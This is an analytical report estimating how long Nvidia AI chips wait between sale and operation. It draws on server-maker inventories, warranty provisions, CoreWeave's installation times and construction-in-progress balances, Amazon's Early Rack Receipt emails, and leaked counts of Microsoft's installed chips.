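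Estimating how many AI chips a server maker holds from its inventory figure is harder than these calculations imply. The inventory also includes memory, cooling parts, ordinary servers and finished racks, and companies rarely say how much of the total is AI chips. A fall in memory prices can lower the figure even if the number of AI chips stays the same. A missing cooling part, which may cost very little, can keep in stock a rack that the bank HSBC valued at about $3 million, according to Epoch AI.

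Nvidia records a chip in its inventory at what it cost to make, while a server maker records it at what it paid Nvidia. With Nvidia's gross margin at about 75%, goods that Nvidia carries at $1 billion would appear in a buyer's inventory at about $4 billion. An analyst adding up inventories across the supply chain would therefore see a rise of about $3 billion after the sale, even though the quantity of goods had not changed.

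Inventory days at a server maker can rise because racks are stuck or because the company is about to ship many more of them. If the server maker in the example expected its cost of sales to double next quarter and stocked up accordingly, it would have $18 billion of inventory and 91 inventory days. But at the new pace, each chip would still spend only about 45 days in stock. One has to check whether shipments rise in the following quarter to tell growth from delay.

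People can also misread order backlogs. An AI-server backlog is the value of orders that the server maker has accepted but not yet delivered, so it measures demand for servers. Some of those orders may be for chips that Nvidia hasn't made yet. A customer can also postpone delivery because its building is late, and the backlog will grow whether the chips are in the server maker's warehouse or still unmade. Only the part of the backlog for which the server maker already holds the chips belongs to the lag.

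Some chips that are not yet switched on don't appear in any supplier's inventory. A cloud company may buy GPUs directly and send them to a contractor for assembly. The contractor holds the chips, but the cloud company owns them and records them in its own accounts. An operator also records the racks waiting in its own warehouse. Supplier inventories can therefore fall while the total number of chips waiting to be switched on rises.

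Nvidia's quarterly report describes a lawsuit accusing the company of misleading shareholders in 2017 and 2018 about channel inventory and the effect of cryptocurrency mining on demand for its GPUs. In March 2026 the court allowed the case to proceed as a class action. The allegations remain unproven, but the dispute illustrates how much outsiders depend on management's remarks about goods that are no longer on a company's balance sheet.

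### Customers without buildings or money

Nvidia doesn't say in its filings how many chips are waiting to be switched on. It does warn that customers may postpone buying new systems because they lack data centers or capital, and that shortages of land, power, buildings or money could delay deployments. It says expanding these resources takes several years.

The two events Nvidia warns about affect the lag differently. If a customer knows its building will be late, it can postpone its order, which delays Nvidia's sale but leaves no chips waiting. If the building falls behind after the chips have arrived, the sale stands and the lag grows. Nvidia doesn't disclose in its filing how often either happens. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning is weak evidence that the problem is common.

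Nvidia's financial commitments are stronger evidence that it expects these shortages to limit sales. By July 2026 it had guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of lease payments for smaller cloud companies. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in connection with an Ohio campus that the developer SB Energy is building for OpenAI. The campus leases cover about 4.25 gigawatts of IT power, more than twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Nvidia expects the first of nine phases to be finished in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028.

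Nvidia believes that its largest cloud customers can secure sites without such help, and that the problem is mainly among smaller cloud companies and AI developers that can't get long-term contracts or cheap financing. It has promised to rent computing capacity from some of the smaller cloud companies if they buy its hardware, and these commitments totaled $36 billion by July. The arrangements remove a financial reason to delay a purchase, but they could lengthen the lag if a company buys hardware before its site is ready. The Ohio project is less likely to lengthen the lag soon, because OpenAI has no reason to accept racks years before the first building is finished.

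### The GB200 racks as a natural experiment

The launch of the GB200 in late 2024 was close to a natural experiment, in which an event researchers don't control changes one factor and they can observe the effect. Sales of the new racks rose quickly in early 2025, while the overheating and leaks described earlier slowed their installation.

Nvidia's revenue kept growing during those months. Epoch AI puts Blackwell revenue at $11 billion in the quarter ended January 2025, and Blackwell's share of sales, mentioned earlier, implies about $23 billion for the next quarter. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, that revenue would mean Nvidia had sold roughly 300,000 Blackwell GPUs by the end of January and 900,000 in total by the end of April. Most of these GPUs were for GB200 systems.

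These figures allow an estimate of the faults' largest plausible effect. With the usual lag of one quarter, the 300,000 GPUs sold by the end of January would have been running by the end of April. If the faults had delayed all of them by another quarter, none would have been running by then. At about 2.5 H100e per GPU, about 750,000 fewer H100e would have been in operation than expected. Vendors had sold roughly 10 million H100e by the end of April, so the operational share would have been 7 or 8 percentage points lower.

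A delay that lasted into the summer would have had a larger effect because Nvidia was selling many more racks by then. If everything sold through April had taken an extra quarter to switch on, about 600,000 GPUs that should have been running by the end of July would still have been idle. That is about 1.5 million H100e, or some 12% of all the compute sold by that date. The real effect was probably smaller in both cases, since some Blackwell GPUs went into other kinds of servers and not every GB200 rack was faulty.

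Nvidia's provisions for warranty claims and product returns offer some independent evidence. When a company sells a product, it sets aside money for the repairs, replacements and refunds it expects to pay for. Nvidia reports these amounts for all its products together, and they relate mainly to its Compute & Networking segment, which includes its AI systems. Subtracting the second quarter from the first half of each year gives:

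| Period | Set aside for warranties and returns | Share of revenue | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | $870 million | 2.0% | $80 million |
| May–July 2025 | $220 million | 0.5% | $156 million |
| February–April 2026 | $329 million | 0.4% | $188 million |
| May–July 2026 | $391 million | 0.4% | $401 million |

The spike in early 2025 coincides with the GB200's problems, and the drop in the following quarter fits Epoch AI's inference that operators began to catch up in the second half of the year. But Nvidia doesn't attribute the $870 million to any one product. Nvidia also recorded the provision when it expected the costs, not when technicians repaired the racks. If a fitting supplied by another company leaked, that company or the server maker may have paid for the repair.

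Sales of Nvidia's older Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, fell sharply as Blackwell took over but rose again in the quarter ended July 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some buyers may have preferred older servers that they could install without trouble. They may also have wanted more Blackwell chips than Nvidia could supply, so the increase doesn't establish that GB200 racks were still hard to install.

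The episode shows that the lag can change quickly for reasons unrelated to a shortage of buildings or electricity. It is less useful for measuring the normal lag. Operators didn't publish how many GB200 racks they had received and how many were running, so estimates of the delay's length come from press reports, and the number of affected racks is unknown.

### GB300 and Vera Rubin

Epoch AI knows of no comparable problem with the GB300, which accounted for two thirds of Blackwell sales by the quarter ended October 2025. Nvidia's provisions are slightly less reassuring, because the balance rose by $663 million between July 2025 and January 2026, while GB300 sales were growing. If Nvidia used about as much of the balance each quarter as it did before and after that period, it set aside about $1 billion, or 0.8% of revenue. That rate is higher than in the surrounding quarters, but less than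 half the rate of early 2025.

The next generation, Vera Rubin, is too new to judge. Nvidia began production shipments in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported $20 billion of revenue from it that quarter. That was 19% of data center revenue, compared with one third for Blackwell in the quarter that ended in January 2025.

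Nvidia's racks were shipping to CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's cloud and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). But the GB200 had also shipped before its problems delayed installations. With a one-quarter lag, racks sold between August and October 2026 would start work between November 2026 and late January 2027, so most of them would not yet be running in early December even if nothing had gone wrong.

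If Nvidia supplies complete compute trays for Vera Rubin, as JP Morgan described, it will find more of the assembly faults while it still owns the hardware. Those faults would raise its work in process and slow its sales, but they wouldn't lengthen the lag between shipping and switching on. Leaks and overheating that appear only in a full rack would still delay chips after Nvidia had sold them.

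## What data center operators disclose about installation

Data center operators handle the last part of the lag, from a rack's arrival to its first paid job, and some tell investors how long that takes. Their accounts also provide indirect evidence, because a new site brings in revenue only once customers can use it, and equipment that an operator owns but hasn't put into service appears separately on its balance sheet. CoreWeave is the best-documented case because its executives regularly have to explain delays to investors.

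### The installation times CoreWeave has given

In May 2025, CoreWeave disclosed a "~3 month installation time" between hardware delivery and monetization, according to Epoch AI. By late 2025, this had fallen to "within weeks". In May 2026, chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal gave new figures, measured from the day CoreWeave receives a powered shell, according to the company's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

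| Date of the statement | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hardware delivered | Revenue begins | About 3 months |
| Late 2025 | Hardware delivered | Revenue begins | "Within weeks" |
| May 2026 | Powered shell received | Fit-out complete | 1 to 2 months on average |
| May 2026 | Powered shell received | Revenue begins | Typically by the third month |

The figures from May 2026 measure the time from receiving a shell to earning revenue. That is a different interval from the one behind "within weeks", so the figures don't show a retreat from that claim. Suppose CoreWeave receives a shell on March 2 and its customer starts paying on May 4. The time from shell to revenue is nine weeks, but a rack delivered on January 19 has waited fifteen weeks by May 4, and one delivered on April 13 has waited three.

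CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, divides a build-out into five phases: power, cooling, networking, servers and software. If the work follows that order, the servers are needed only toward the end, so a fit-out could take two months and the chips could still start earning revenue within weeks of delivery.

All of these times exclude the wait before delivery and include the short wait between acceptance and the first paid job. In the invented GB300 example, those waits are seven weeks and two weeks, so the deployment lag is five weeks longer than the installation time. An installation time of three months therefore means a lag of 18 weeks. If "within weeks" means four weeks, the lag is nine weeks. When the stock of sold compute triples every year, the operational share is 0.68 with the longer lag and 0.83 with the shorter one.

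The time before delivery makes up about two fifths of the 18-week lag but more than three quarters of the nine-week lag. So as operators install chips faster, their installation times account for less of the total lag, and the weeks at the server maker account for more.

### How typical CoreWeave is

CoreWeave has good reason to present itself as fast because customers want the newest chips early. Intrator told investors in May 2026 that the company had "best-in-class dock-to-live times", but gave no number. "Within weeks" is also vague, and may describe only sites where everything went well.

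Agrawal's average of one to two months is more credible, because he gave it to explain why new sites were holding down the company's profit margin, and a longer fit-out would have explained that better. But an average doesn't show how long the slowest sites take.

Some evidence also supports the claim that CoreWeave installed chips faster during 2025. On the May 2025 call, Intrator credited quicker delivery of computing power for first-quarter revenue of $982 million, which an analyst put 14% above expectations, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Beating a forecast is weak evidence of faster installation, though, because the forecast may have been too low.

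CoreWeave probably has more to lose from an idle rack than a richer company. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis survey data that put the price of a GB300 GPU on a long rental contract at $3.96 an hour in August 2025. At that price, a month's delay to a rack of 72 GPUs postpones about $208,000 of revenue. CoreWeave can also draw on most of its term loans only as data centers go into operation, so it has to finance idle equipment another way. Google or Meta can more easily afford to buy chips early and leave them idle.

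However, CoreWeave depends heavily on landlords. In the first quarter of 2026 it added more than 400 megawatts of contracted capacity, all of it leased, and it expected to open its first self-built site later that year. A company that builds its own data centers may find it easier to match chip deliveries to the construction schedule. CoreWeave may therefore install chips faster than average once a building is ready, but be more exposed to construction delays.

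CoreWeave installs only a small part of the world's AI chips. It expected to end 2025 with more than 850 megawatts of active power, its measure of the electrical capacity it has in use. If all of that supplies IT equipment, it could run roughly 0.6 to 1.0 million H100 equivalents, depending on the mix of chips. That would be 4% to 6% of the worldwide total in operation, which is 16 million if the lag was one quarter. Microsoft is much larger, but it reported cutting installation time by nearly 20% without giving the number of days, so its disclosure can't replace CoreWeave's figures.

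### Meta's contract as a check

CoreWeave's revenue is a fairly good measure of whether its capacity is operational. The company books no revenue from a site during the fit-out. Once the capacity is available, many customers have to pay for what they reserved whether or not they use it, under take-or-pay contracts, so idle chips can still bring in revenue.

Epoch AI uses this to check how much of a large contract was running. In late September 2025, news broke that Meta had agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion for computing power through the end of 2031. That is about $2.3 billion a year over slightly more than six years. Intrator said the capacity would come online in 2026.

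CoreWeave doesn't publish Meta's payments, but its report for the first quarter of 2026 shows how large they could be at most. One customer accounted for 45% of revenue, another for 20%, and no other customer for more than 10%. Epoch AI identifies the largest as Microsoft, which had long dominated CoreWeave's sales, and the second as OpenAI, which had signed contracts worth $22 billion in 2025. On that reading, Meta accounted for at most 10% of about $2 billion in revenue, or $200 million for the quarter. That is equivalent to $800 million a year, about 35% of the contract's average yearly value.

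The inference depends on who the customers are. If Meta rather than OpenAI was the customer with 20% of revenue, it was paying at a rate of about $1.6 billion a year, or 70% of the contract's annual average. Epoch AI considers its identification of the customers almost certain, and OpenAI's larger contracts make that identification plausible.

The 35% ceiling is probably too high in one respect, because some of the $200 million may have come from older agreements with Meta. CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) describes the new contract as an expansion of an existing relationship. If payments start low and rise, the contract's full yearly rate must also be higher than $2.3 billion, which would lower the percentage further.

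However, 35% is an average for the quarter and could understate how much was running by March 31. If Meta's payments rose steadily from zero on January 1, a 35% average would mean they had reached 70% of the full rate by the end of the quarter.

The low revenue may have had causes other than chips waiting to be switched on. CoreWeave says it commits to buying computing equipment when it signs multiyear contracts, so it may have received Meta's chips months after September. The chips could have gone into service within weeks of arriving and still earned little in the first quarter. The time from signing to full revenue includes ordering, manufacturing and any wait for a start date the customer chose, so it sets no upper or lower limit on the deployment lag.

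The check is more useful for catching another mistake, counting contracts as computing power. Besides the CoreWeave deal, Meta reportedly agreed in 2025 to rent capacity from Google, Oracle and Nebius. Epoch AI estimates that the four deals are worth a combined $7 to 8 billion a year, assuming the Oracle deal lasts six years. At its median price of $1.34 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 600,000 to 680,000 H100e. But Epoch AI's median estimate of what Meta was renting at the end of 2025 is 91,000 H100e, and it allows a 25% chance that none of the capacity had started. Counting the contracts in full would raise its estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs from 1.0 million H100e to about 1.5 million.

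Contracts for buildings can mislead in the same way. In the spring of 2026, CoreWeave had more than 3.5 gigawatts of power under contract but only slightly more than 1 gigawatt active. It expected most of the remaining 2.5 gigawatts to become available by the end of 2027 and may not have bought the hardware for it yet, so the gap doesn't measure idle chips.

### What spending and margins add

OpenAI's cloud bills provide a larger check on whether reported capacity was available for use. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate OpenAI's spending rate at the end of each year, then divides that rate by the price of an H100e-hour. The result for the end of 2025 is 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million it derives from OpenAI's reported 1.9 gigawatts. The similarity of the two estimates makes it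 less likely that the 1.9 gigawatts included much capacity that wasn't yet available.

The two estimates match less closely for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and electrical capacity implies 384,000. Yearly bills are hard to convert into capacity on a particular day when spending is growing quickly, because capacity that starts in December adds little to that year's bill. Epoch AI suggests that this may partly explain a similar mismatch for Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on computing in 2025 but, by OpenAI's estimate, had about three quarters as much electrical capacity at the end of the year.

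CoreWeave's profit margin gives a rough idea of how much of its capacity was in fit-out. During fit-out, the company pays for the lease and electricity and records depreciation on the servers, but the capacity earns no revenue. CoreWeave's adjusted operating margin fell from 16% in the third quarter of 2025 to 1% in the first quarter of 2026. At a 16% margin, the first quarter's $2.1 billion of revenue would have produced about $336 million of adjusted operating income instead of $21 million. The $315 million difference is about 15% of that quarter's adjusted costs.

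If sites without revenue caused the whole fall in margin, they accounted for about 15 percentage points more of CoreWeave's costs than at the earlier margin. This is likely an overestimate, because the company was also hiring and spending more on marketing, and because late buildings had kept its costs unusually low in the third quarter of 2025. But Agrawal attributed the low margin to timing and expected it to recover as the sites began to earn money.

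Revenue alone is not a reliable measure of how many chips are in use, because rental prices change. Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026) reported that CoreWeave's revenue was $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 23% more than in the first. Intrator said prices for Nvidia's leading chips were setting new highs, so the number of chips in use may have grown more slowly than revenue.

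### Construction in progress and depreciation

When a company buys equipment that will last for years, it charges the cost against profit gradually over the equipment's expected life, through depreciation. Depreciation starts when the equipment enters service, to match the cost to the period in which the company benefits. Until then, the cost is part of construction in progress, the balance-sheet line for assets that the company has paid for or is building but has not yet put into service.

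The owner of a $3 million rack with an expected life of six years records about $42,000 of depreciation a month once the rack is in service, but none while it waits in a warehouse. A company with a large balance of construction in progress may therefore have many chips waiting, and its depreciation will rise when they enter service.

Depreciation can also indicate how long equipment has been in service. Epoch AI applies a six-year schedule to the $6 billion that xAI's first Colossus data center cost in 2024. If depreciation began in early September, the first calendar year would include four months of it, or about $333 million. An analyst who knew the cost, the schedule and the first year's depreciation could calculate that the equipment had been in service for four months. But most companies combine many purchases in one depreciation figure, so analysts can't do this calculation for a particular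 group of chips.

Companies can also record equipment as in service before it does any work. CoreWeave depreciates servers during the fit-out, so its construction in progress excludes racks that technicians are still connecting. Equipment is therefore missing from that balance for most or all of the one to two months the fit-out takes. Another operator might not start depreciation until its racks pass their tests. With the same purchases and installation times, it would report more construction in progress than CoreWeave.

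CoreWeave also uses an unusual definition of capital expenditure, or capex. Most companies count spending on equipment and buildings as capex whether or not the assets are in service. CoreWeave leaves construction in progress out of capex until it deploys the equipment. Its reported capex is therefore roughly the value of what entered service during the quarter. Adding the change in construction in progress gives an estimate of what it acquired or built:

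| | July–September 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entered service (reported capex) | $1.9 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Change in construction in progress | +$2.8 billion | About zero |
| Acquired or built (sum) | $4.7 billion | About $6.8 billion |
| Active power at the end of the quarter | About 590 megawatts | More than 1,000 megawatts |
| Revenue | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion |

CoreWeave's capex was $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025, but it took on about two and a half times that amount. Comparing its capex with Nvidia's sales could therefore easily make CoreWeave's purchases that quarter look too small.

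### Equipment waiting for a late building

The gap between purchases and deployment in that quarter arose because one outside developer was late delivering powered shells. CoreWeave said its construction in progress grew to $6.9 billion as a direct result. This is unusually clear evidence that equipment was waiting because a site was not ready. Around the same time in 2025, CoreWeave was describing its installation time as "within weeks". Both can be true, since a company may install racks quickly in finished buildings while other racks wait for a building.

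When an analyst asked whether the problem was a shortage of electricity or of workers, Intrator replied that there was plenty of power and that the difficulty was finishing the buildings. He didn't identify the developer or say which part of the building was late. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also said that chips could not be plugged in because there weren't enough finished buildings.

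The delay led CoreWeave to cut its 2025 capex forecast from $20-23 billion in May to $12-14 billion in November. It said most of the reduction would appear as higher construction in progress, because equipment would be waiting for the data center shells. The customer agreed to a later schedule and extended the contract, so CoreWeave postponed the revenue but kept the contract's value.

Agrawal expected most of the postponed equipment to enter service in the first quarter of 2026. CoreWeave reported much higher capex that quarter, but its construction in progress stayed roughly the same because new equipment and construction replaced what had entered service. The balance therefore doesn't show how many of the delayed racks had entered service.

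Intrator argued that delays would matter less as CoreWeave grew. An unfinished site of 200 or 300 megawatts is large compared with 590 megawatts of active power, while a delay of a week or two at a 100-megawatt site would hardly affect a company running 2.9 gigawatts. That is a reasonable argument about revenue, but the chips assigned to a late site still sit idle just as long. Intrator also called the problem systemic, and if shortages delay many buildings at once, using more developers won't even out the delays.

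### From a balance to a waiting time

Dividing the stock of equipment not yet in service by the amount added each quarter gives an implied waiting time, much as inventory days do for a server maker:

implied wait = construction in progress / additions during the quarter × days in the quarter

For CoreWeave at the end of September 2025, this is $6.9 billion / $4.7 billion × 92, or about 135 days. Dividing instead by the $1.9 billion that entered service gives 334 days. That figure holds only if the slow pace of a quarter in which a building was delayed continued for most of a year, and neither CoreWeave's forecast nor its later capital spending supports that.

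The formula gives the average wait only when the amounts entering and leaving the balance are steady. A rougher calculation doesn't need this assumption. CoreWeave had $4.1 billion of construction in progress at the end of June, and $1.9 billion of assets entered service over the next three months. Unless the company wrote off or sold some of the assets, at least $2.2 billion of the June balance was still there at the end of September. About a third of the $6.9 billion September balance had therefore been waiting for more than three months.

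Some of the $2.2 billion may have been buildings, cooling plants or electrical equipment, so a third of CoreWeave's undeployed chips had not necessarily waited that long. The company was also preparing its own data centers in Kenilworth, New Jersey, and Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and a building under construction can stay in the balance for many months before anyone installs a server.

The construction-in-progress balance sets a ceiling on the number of chips it could include. At about $3 million a rack, $6.9 billion would buy 2,300 racks with 166,000 GPUs, or roughly 410,000 H100e. The actual number was lower because some of the money had gone into networking, storage and construction. Racks in fit-out would be extra, since they had already left the balance.

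The same calculation is less certain for March 2026. CoreWeave had forecast that construction in progress would rise further in the fourth quarter, so the balance was probably above $6.9 billion. With first-quarter additions of $6.8 billion, a balance of $6.9 billion would imply a wait of 91 days, and each additional $1 billion in the balance would add about 13 days. The balance again includes buildings, which makes the implied wait too long for chips, but the estimate also excludes the fit-out and the time at a server maker.

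Land, buildings and advance payments affect the implied wait more at companies that construct most of their own data centers. A hypothetical operator that has $50 billion of construction in progress and adds $25 billion every quarter has an implied wait of two quarters, or six months. If $8 billion of each quarter's additions are land and buildings that take a year to enter service, they account for $32 billion of the balance. The other $18 billion is computing equipment, which the operator adds at $17 billion a quarter, so the equipment's wait is about 96 days.

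If $4 billion of that $18 billion consists of advance payments for chips the vendor hasn't delivered, the estimated wait after delivery falls from six months to about 75 days. Construction in progress at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the value of waiting chips, unless the company reports computing equipment separately. Either way, the figure excludes equipment the company has begun to depreciate and chips that a server maker still owns.

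Interest costs may also indicate how quickly equipment is installed. While an asset is under construction, a company can add some of the interest on the money it has spent to the asset's cost, instead of deducting that interest from profit immediately. If equipment enters service sooner, the company adds less interest to its cost and reports a higher interest expense. CoreWeave's interest expense in the first quarter of 2025 was $264 million, higher than it had expected, because fewer days passed between paying vendors and putting equipment into service.

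Agrawal attributes the shorter interval to better payment terms from vendors, according to MarketBeat's transcript, so it may not reflect faster installation. If CoreWeave pays for a rack 30 days later but installs it on the same date, the interval shrinks by 30 days even though the rack starts running no sooner.

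## Reports of chips kept in storage

Balance sheets rarely separate waiting chips from unfinished buildings, so executives' remarks and leaked documents about stored hardware are useful even when they contain few numbers. The best-known remark came from Microsoft's Satya Nadella in the fall of 2025. Besides citing the shortage of finished buildings mentioned earlier, he said that the company's biggest problem was now electricity rather than a surplus of computing power, and that it might have a pile of chips it couldn't plug in, according to 龙's article *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* on a Chinese financial news site.

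Nadella had little reason to invent the problem, so his remark is good evidence that unready sites were delaying some of Microsoft's chips. But he didn't say how many chips were waiting or for how long, and a large number would have been normal. Epoch AI attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, which would mean Microsoft had bought about 2.7 million H100e from Nvidia by the end of 2025. If that stock had tripled in a year, an ordinary one-quarter lag would have left about 650,000 H100e waiting, some of them still at server makers, even if every building had been on time.

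### Amazon's Early Rack Receipt

In October 2026, Business Insider reported on internal Amazon emails from August about a new process called Early Rack Receipt. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks that month, and one email included a projection of another $3 billion a month "for the foreseeable future", according to *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026). Some AWS sites had room for more racks but too little electricity to switch them on, so the company was keeping finished racks in intermediate warehouses.

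Until then, AWS had taken ownership of racks only once they were finished and delivered to a data center, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). 龙 adds that Amazon used to pay only after installation, so its suppliers had to finance the hardware in the meantime. SecurityDog explains in *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (2026) that Amazon now takes and pays for the racks earlier because suppliers might otherwise sell scarce hardware to someone else.

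The new process changes who owns a rack in storage, but not necessarily how long it stays there. Suppose a server maker used to keep a finished rack for eight weeks until an AWS site was ready, and Amazon now keeps it in its warehouse for the same eight weeks. The server maker's inventory falls and Amazon's construction in progress rises, but the deployment lag is unchanged, because Nvidia booked its sale when the server maker received the chips. The lag would grow only if Amazon also ordered racks earlier than it would have under the old process.

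An Amazon spokesperson said that the company regularly stores finished hardware near its sites until power is available, and called this "best business practice". In one of the emails, an AWS team had complained that it lacked "a clear forecasted path" for getting the racks into data centers. The spokesperson denied that this was true of the whole company. One team's difficulties in August are weak evidence of a company-wide planning failure, but Amazon hasn't supported its denial by saying how many racks are in storage or how long they stay there.

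Some of the financial evidence reported alongside the emails has little to do with stored racks. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was negative $7.6 billion for the 12 months that ended in June 2026. The deliveries described in the emails came later, so they can't have caused the shortfall. 龙 also points out that the deliveries expected in August and September add up to $8 billion, about the value of the Nvidia chips that Amazon was trying to sell to outside investors and lease back in October. But the Financial Times' sources said that those chips were already installed in more than ten data centers. If so, the matching totals are a coincidence, and the sale isn't evidence of idle hardware.

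### From monthly deliveries to a stock of idle chips

The $3 billion a month is a rate of delivery, and the emails don't give the total in storage. When deliveries are steady, the two are related as follows:

stored stock = monthly deliveries × share that goes into storage × average months in storage

Converting the value of the deliveries into a number of chips requires a price per rack. ServeTheHome uses a rough figure of $3.7 million for a GB200 NVL72 and expects the GB300 version to cost somewhat more. HSBC's estimate was about $3 million. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis finding that the largest cloud companies get servers 5% to 10% cheaper, so Amazon may pay less than smaller customers.

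| $3 billion of GB300 racks | At $3.7 million a rack | At $3 million a rack |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 810 | 1,000 |
| GPUs | 58,000 | 72,000 |
| H100e | 148,000 | 182,000 |
| IT power needed | 130 megawatts | 160 megawatts |

At the higher price, the amount of idle compute in Amazon's warehouses would be:

| Share of racks that go into storage | One month in storage | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
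| 25% | 37,000 H100e | 111,000 H100e | 221,000 H100e |
| 50% | 74,000 H100e | 221,000 H100e | 443,000 H100e |
| 100% | 148,000 H100e | 443,000 H100e | 885,000 H100e |

The largest figure is 24 times the smallest, and the published emails don't narrow the range. The warehouses couldn't reach the levels in the six-month column until early 2027, because deliveries began in August.

The emails are enough to calculate an upper limit on Amazon's stored racks. If deliveries went as planned and AWS installed none of these racks, it would have had $14 billion worth of them, or about 690,000 H100e, by the end of November 2026. If the world's stock of sold compute has grown 2.7-fold a year, as calculated earlier, it was about 50 million H100e by then. Amazon's stored racks would therefore be about 1.4% of all compute sold.

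The real figure is probably much lower, because the process seems to cover most of the Nvidia hardware Amazon buys. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. The same share of its revenue from August to October 2026 would be about $9.5 billion, compared with the $11 billion of racks projected in the emails for those months. The comparison is rough, since rack prices include other companies' parts and the server maker's margin, and Amazon's share may have grown. But the amounts are close enough to suggest that the $3 billion a month includes racks that go into a finished hall within days.

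Amazon's storage also adds little to the average lag. If Amazon bought 9% of what Nvidia sold, and every rack it bought waited an extra three months, the average lag across Nvidia's sales would grow by about eight days.

龙 extrapolates from Amazon to estimate that all the large cloud companies together have tens of billions of dollars of hardware in warehouses. That may be right, but it wouldn't be evidence of an unusual delay. Nvidia's data center revenue was about $105 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so even a one-month lag would mean about $35 billion of its products were between sale and operation.

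### How many AI chips Microsoft has installed

The leaks about Microsoft concern installed chips, not stored ones. In August 2026, The Guardian, working with the technology writer Ed Zitron, reported that Microsoft had installed about 2.2 million AI chips. The figure came from internal documents and was less than half of what some analysts had projected, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Is Significantly Behind Its Own Targets For AI Chip Deployment* (2026). Sources at Microsoft also said the total had barely changed in a year.

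The higher projections are based on electrical capacity. ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026) explains that Microsoft's statements and an internal presentation suggest the company has about 10 gigawatts of data center capacity. If all of that were for AI, it could power about 6.4 million chips at about 1,560 watts each. Adding the 5 gigawatts Microsoft says it has built during its AI expansion to its 1.23 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2024 gives a more cautious estimate of about 4 million chips. Microsoft said The Guardian's estimates were inaccurate and relied on incorrect assumptions, but didn't say which assumptions were wrong.

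Both projections had assumed that most or all of the new capacity was for AI, which soon looked doubtful. In September, Bloomberg reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts were for AI chips, according to 李 in *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*. At 1,560 watts a chip, 2 gigawatts would supply only 1.3 million chips, so the 2.2 million in the leak would exceed the number that capacity could power instead of falling short of it.

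The remaining mismatch may come from different ways of measuring power. A later article, *Where're All The AI Chips?* (Zitron, 2026), gives the total for the leaked fleet as 1.993 gigawatts and about $50 billion of GPUs, mostly H100s and H200s. That is 906 watts a chip. An H100 alone is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch AI estimates that it needs about 1,470 watts when its share of the server and other computing equipment is included. So 1.993 gigawatts may be the rated power of the chips alone. Alternatively, the fleet may include many older chips that use less electricity.

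The choice matters when one compares the fleet with Microsoft's purchases:

| Basis | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Bought from Nvidia by the end of 2025 (21% of Nvidia's total) | 2.7 |
| Installed, if 2 gigawatts is IT power and the mix of chips resembles OpenAI's | 1.9 |
| Installed, if 0.5 million of the 2.2 million chips are Blackwells and the rest match the H100 | 3.0 |

If the 1.9 million estimate is right, almost a third of the chips Microsoft bought by the end of 2025 still weren't running eight months later. The 3.0 million estimate would mean they were all running, though it would be lower if many of the chips are A100s, the generation before the H100. Including purchases made in 2026 would widen the gap between chips bought and chips running in both cases, and including AMD chips would slightly increase the number bought.

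Zitron uses Bloomberg's figures to argue that Microsoft has misled investors about its capacity. But the other 10 gigawatts mostly supply general-purpose computing, and new data center capacity doesn't necessarily include GPUs, so that figure isn't a measure of AI chips that Microsoft has failed to install.

The number of Blackwell GPUs is a better test for a long lag, because Nvidia sold hardly any before late 2024. Nvidia's public statements suggested that Microsoft should have about 1 million, but the leaked documents showed fewer than half that many installed. Purchases also suggest a gap. Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025, and a 21% share for Microsoft would be 630,000. With a two-quarter lag, all of them should have been running by the end of April 2026. At least 130,000 Blackwells, or about 330,000 H100e, therefore seem to be missing from the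 mid-2026 count, not including any that Nvidia sold after October.

This is the best evidence in the leak for an unusually long delay, but Microsoft's share of Nvidia's sales is uncertain. The 21% comes mainly from analysts' estimates for 2024, which Epoch AI extended to 2025. Epoch AI also calculated the share from Microsoft's capital spending and got 18%, or 540,000 Blackwells by October 2025. Using that share would remove most of the 130,000 gap, but not the much larger gap from the figure of one million based on Nvidia's statements.

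The documents may also leave out chips that Microsoft has set aside for OpenAI. Zitron says he couldn't verify whether the 2.2 million included them. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Microsoft was one of its main suppliers, so leaving out those chips could account for the whole gap.

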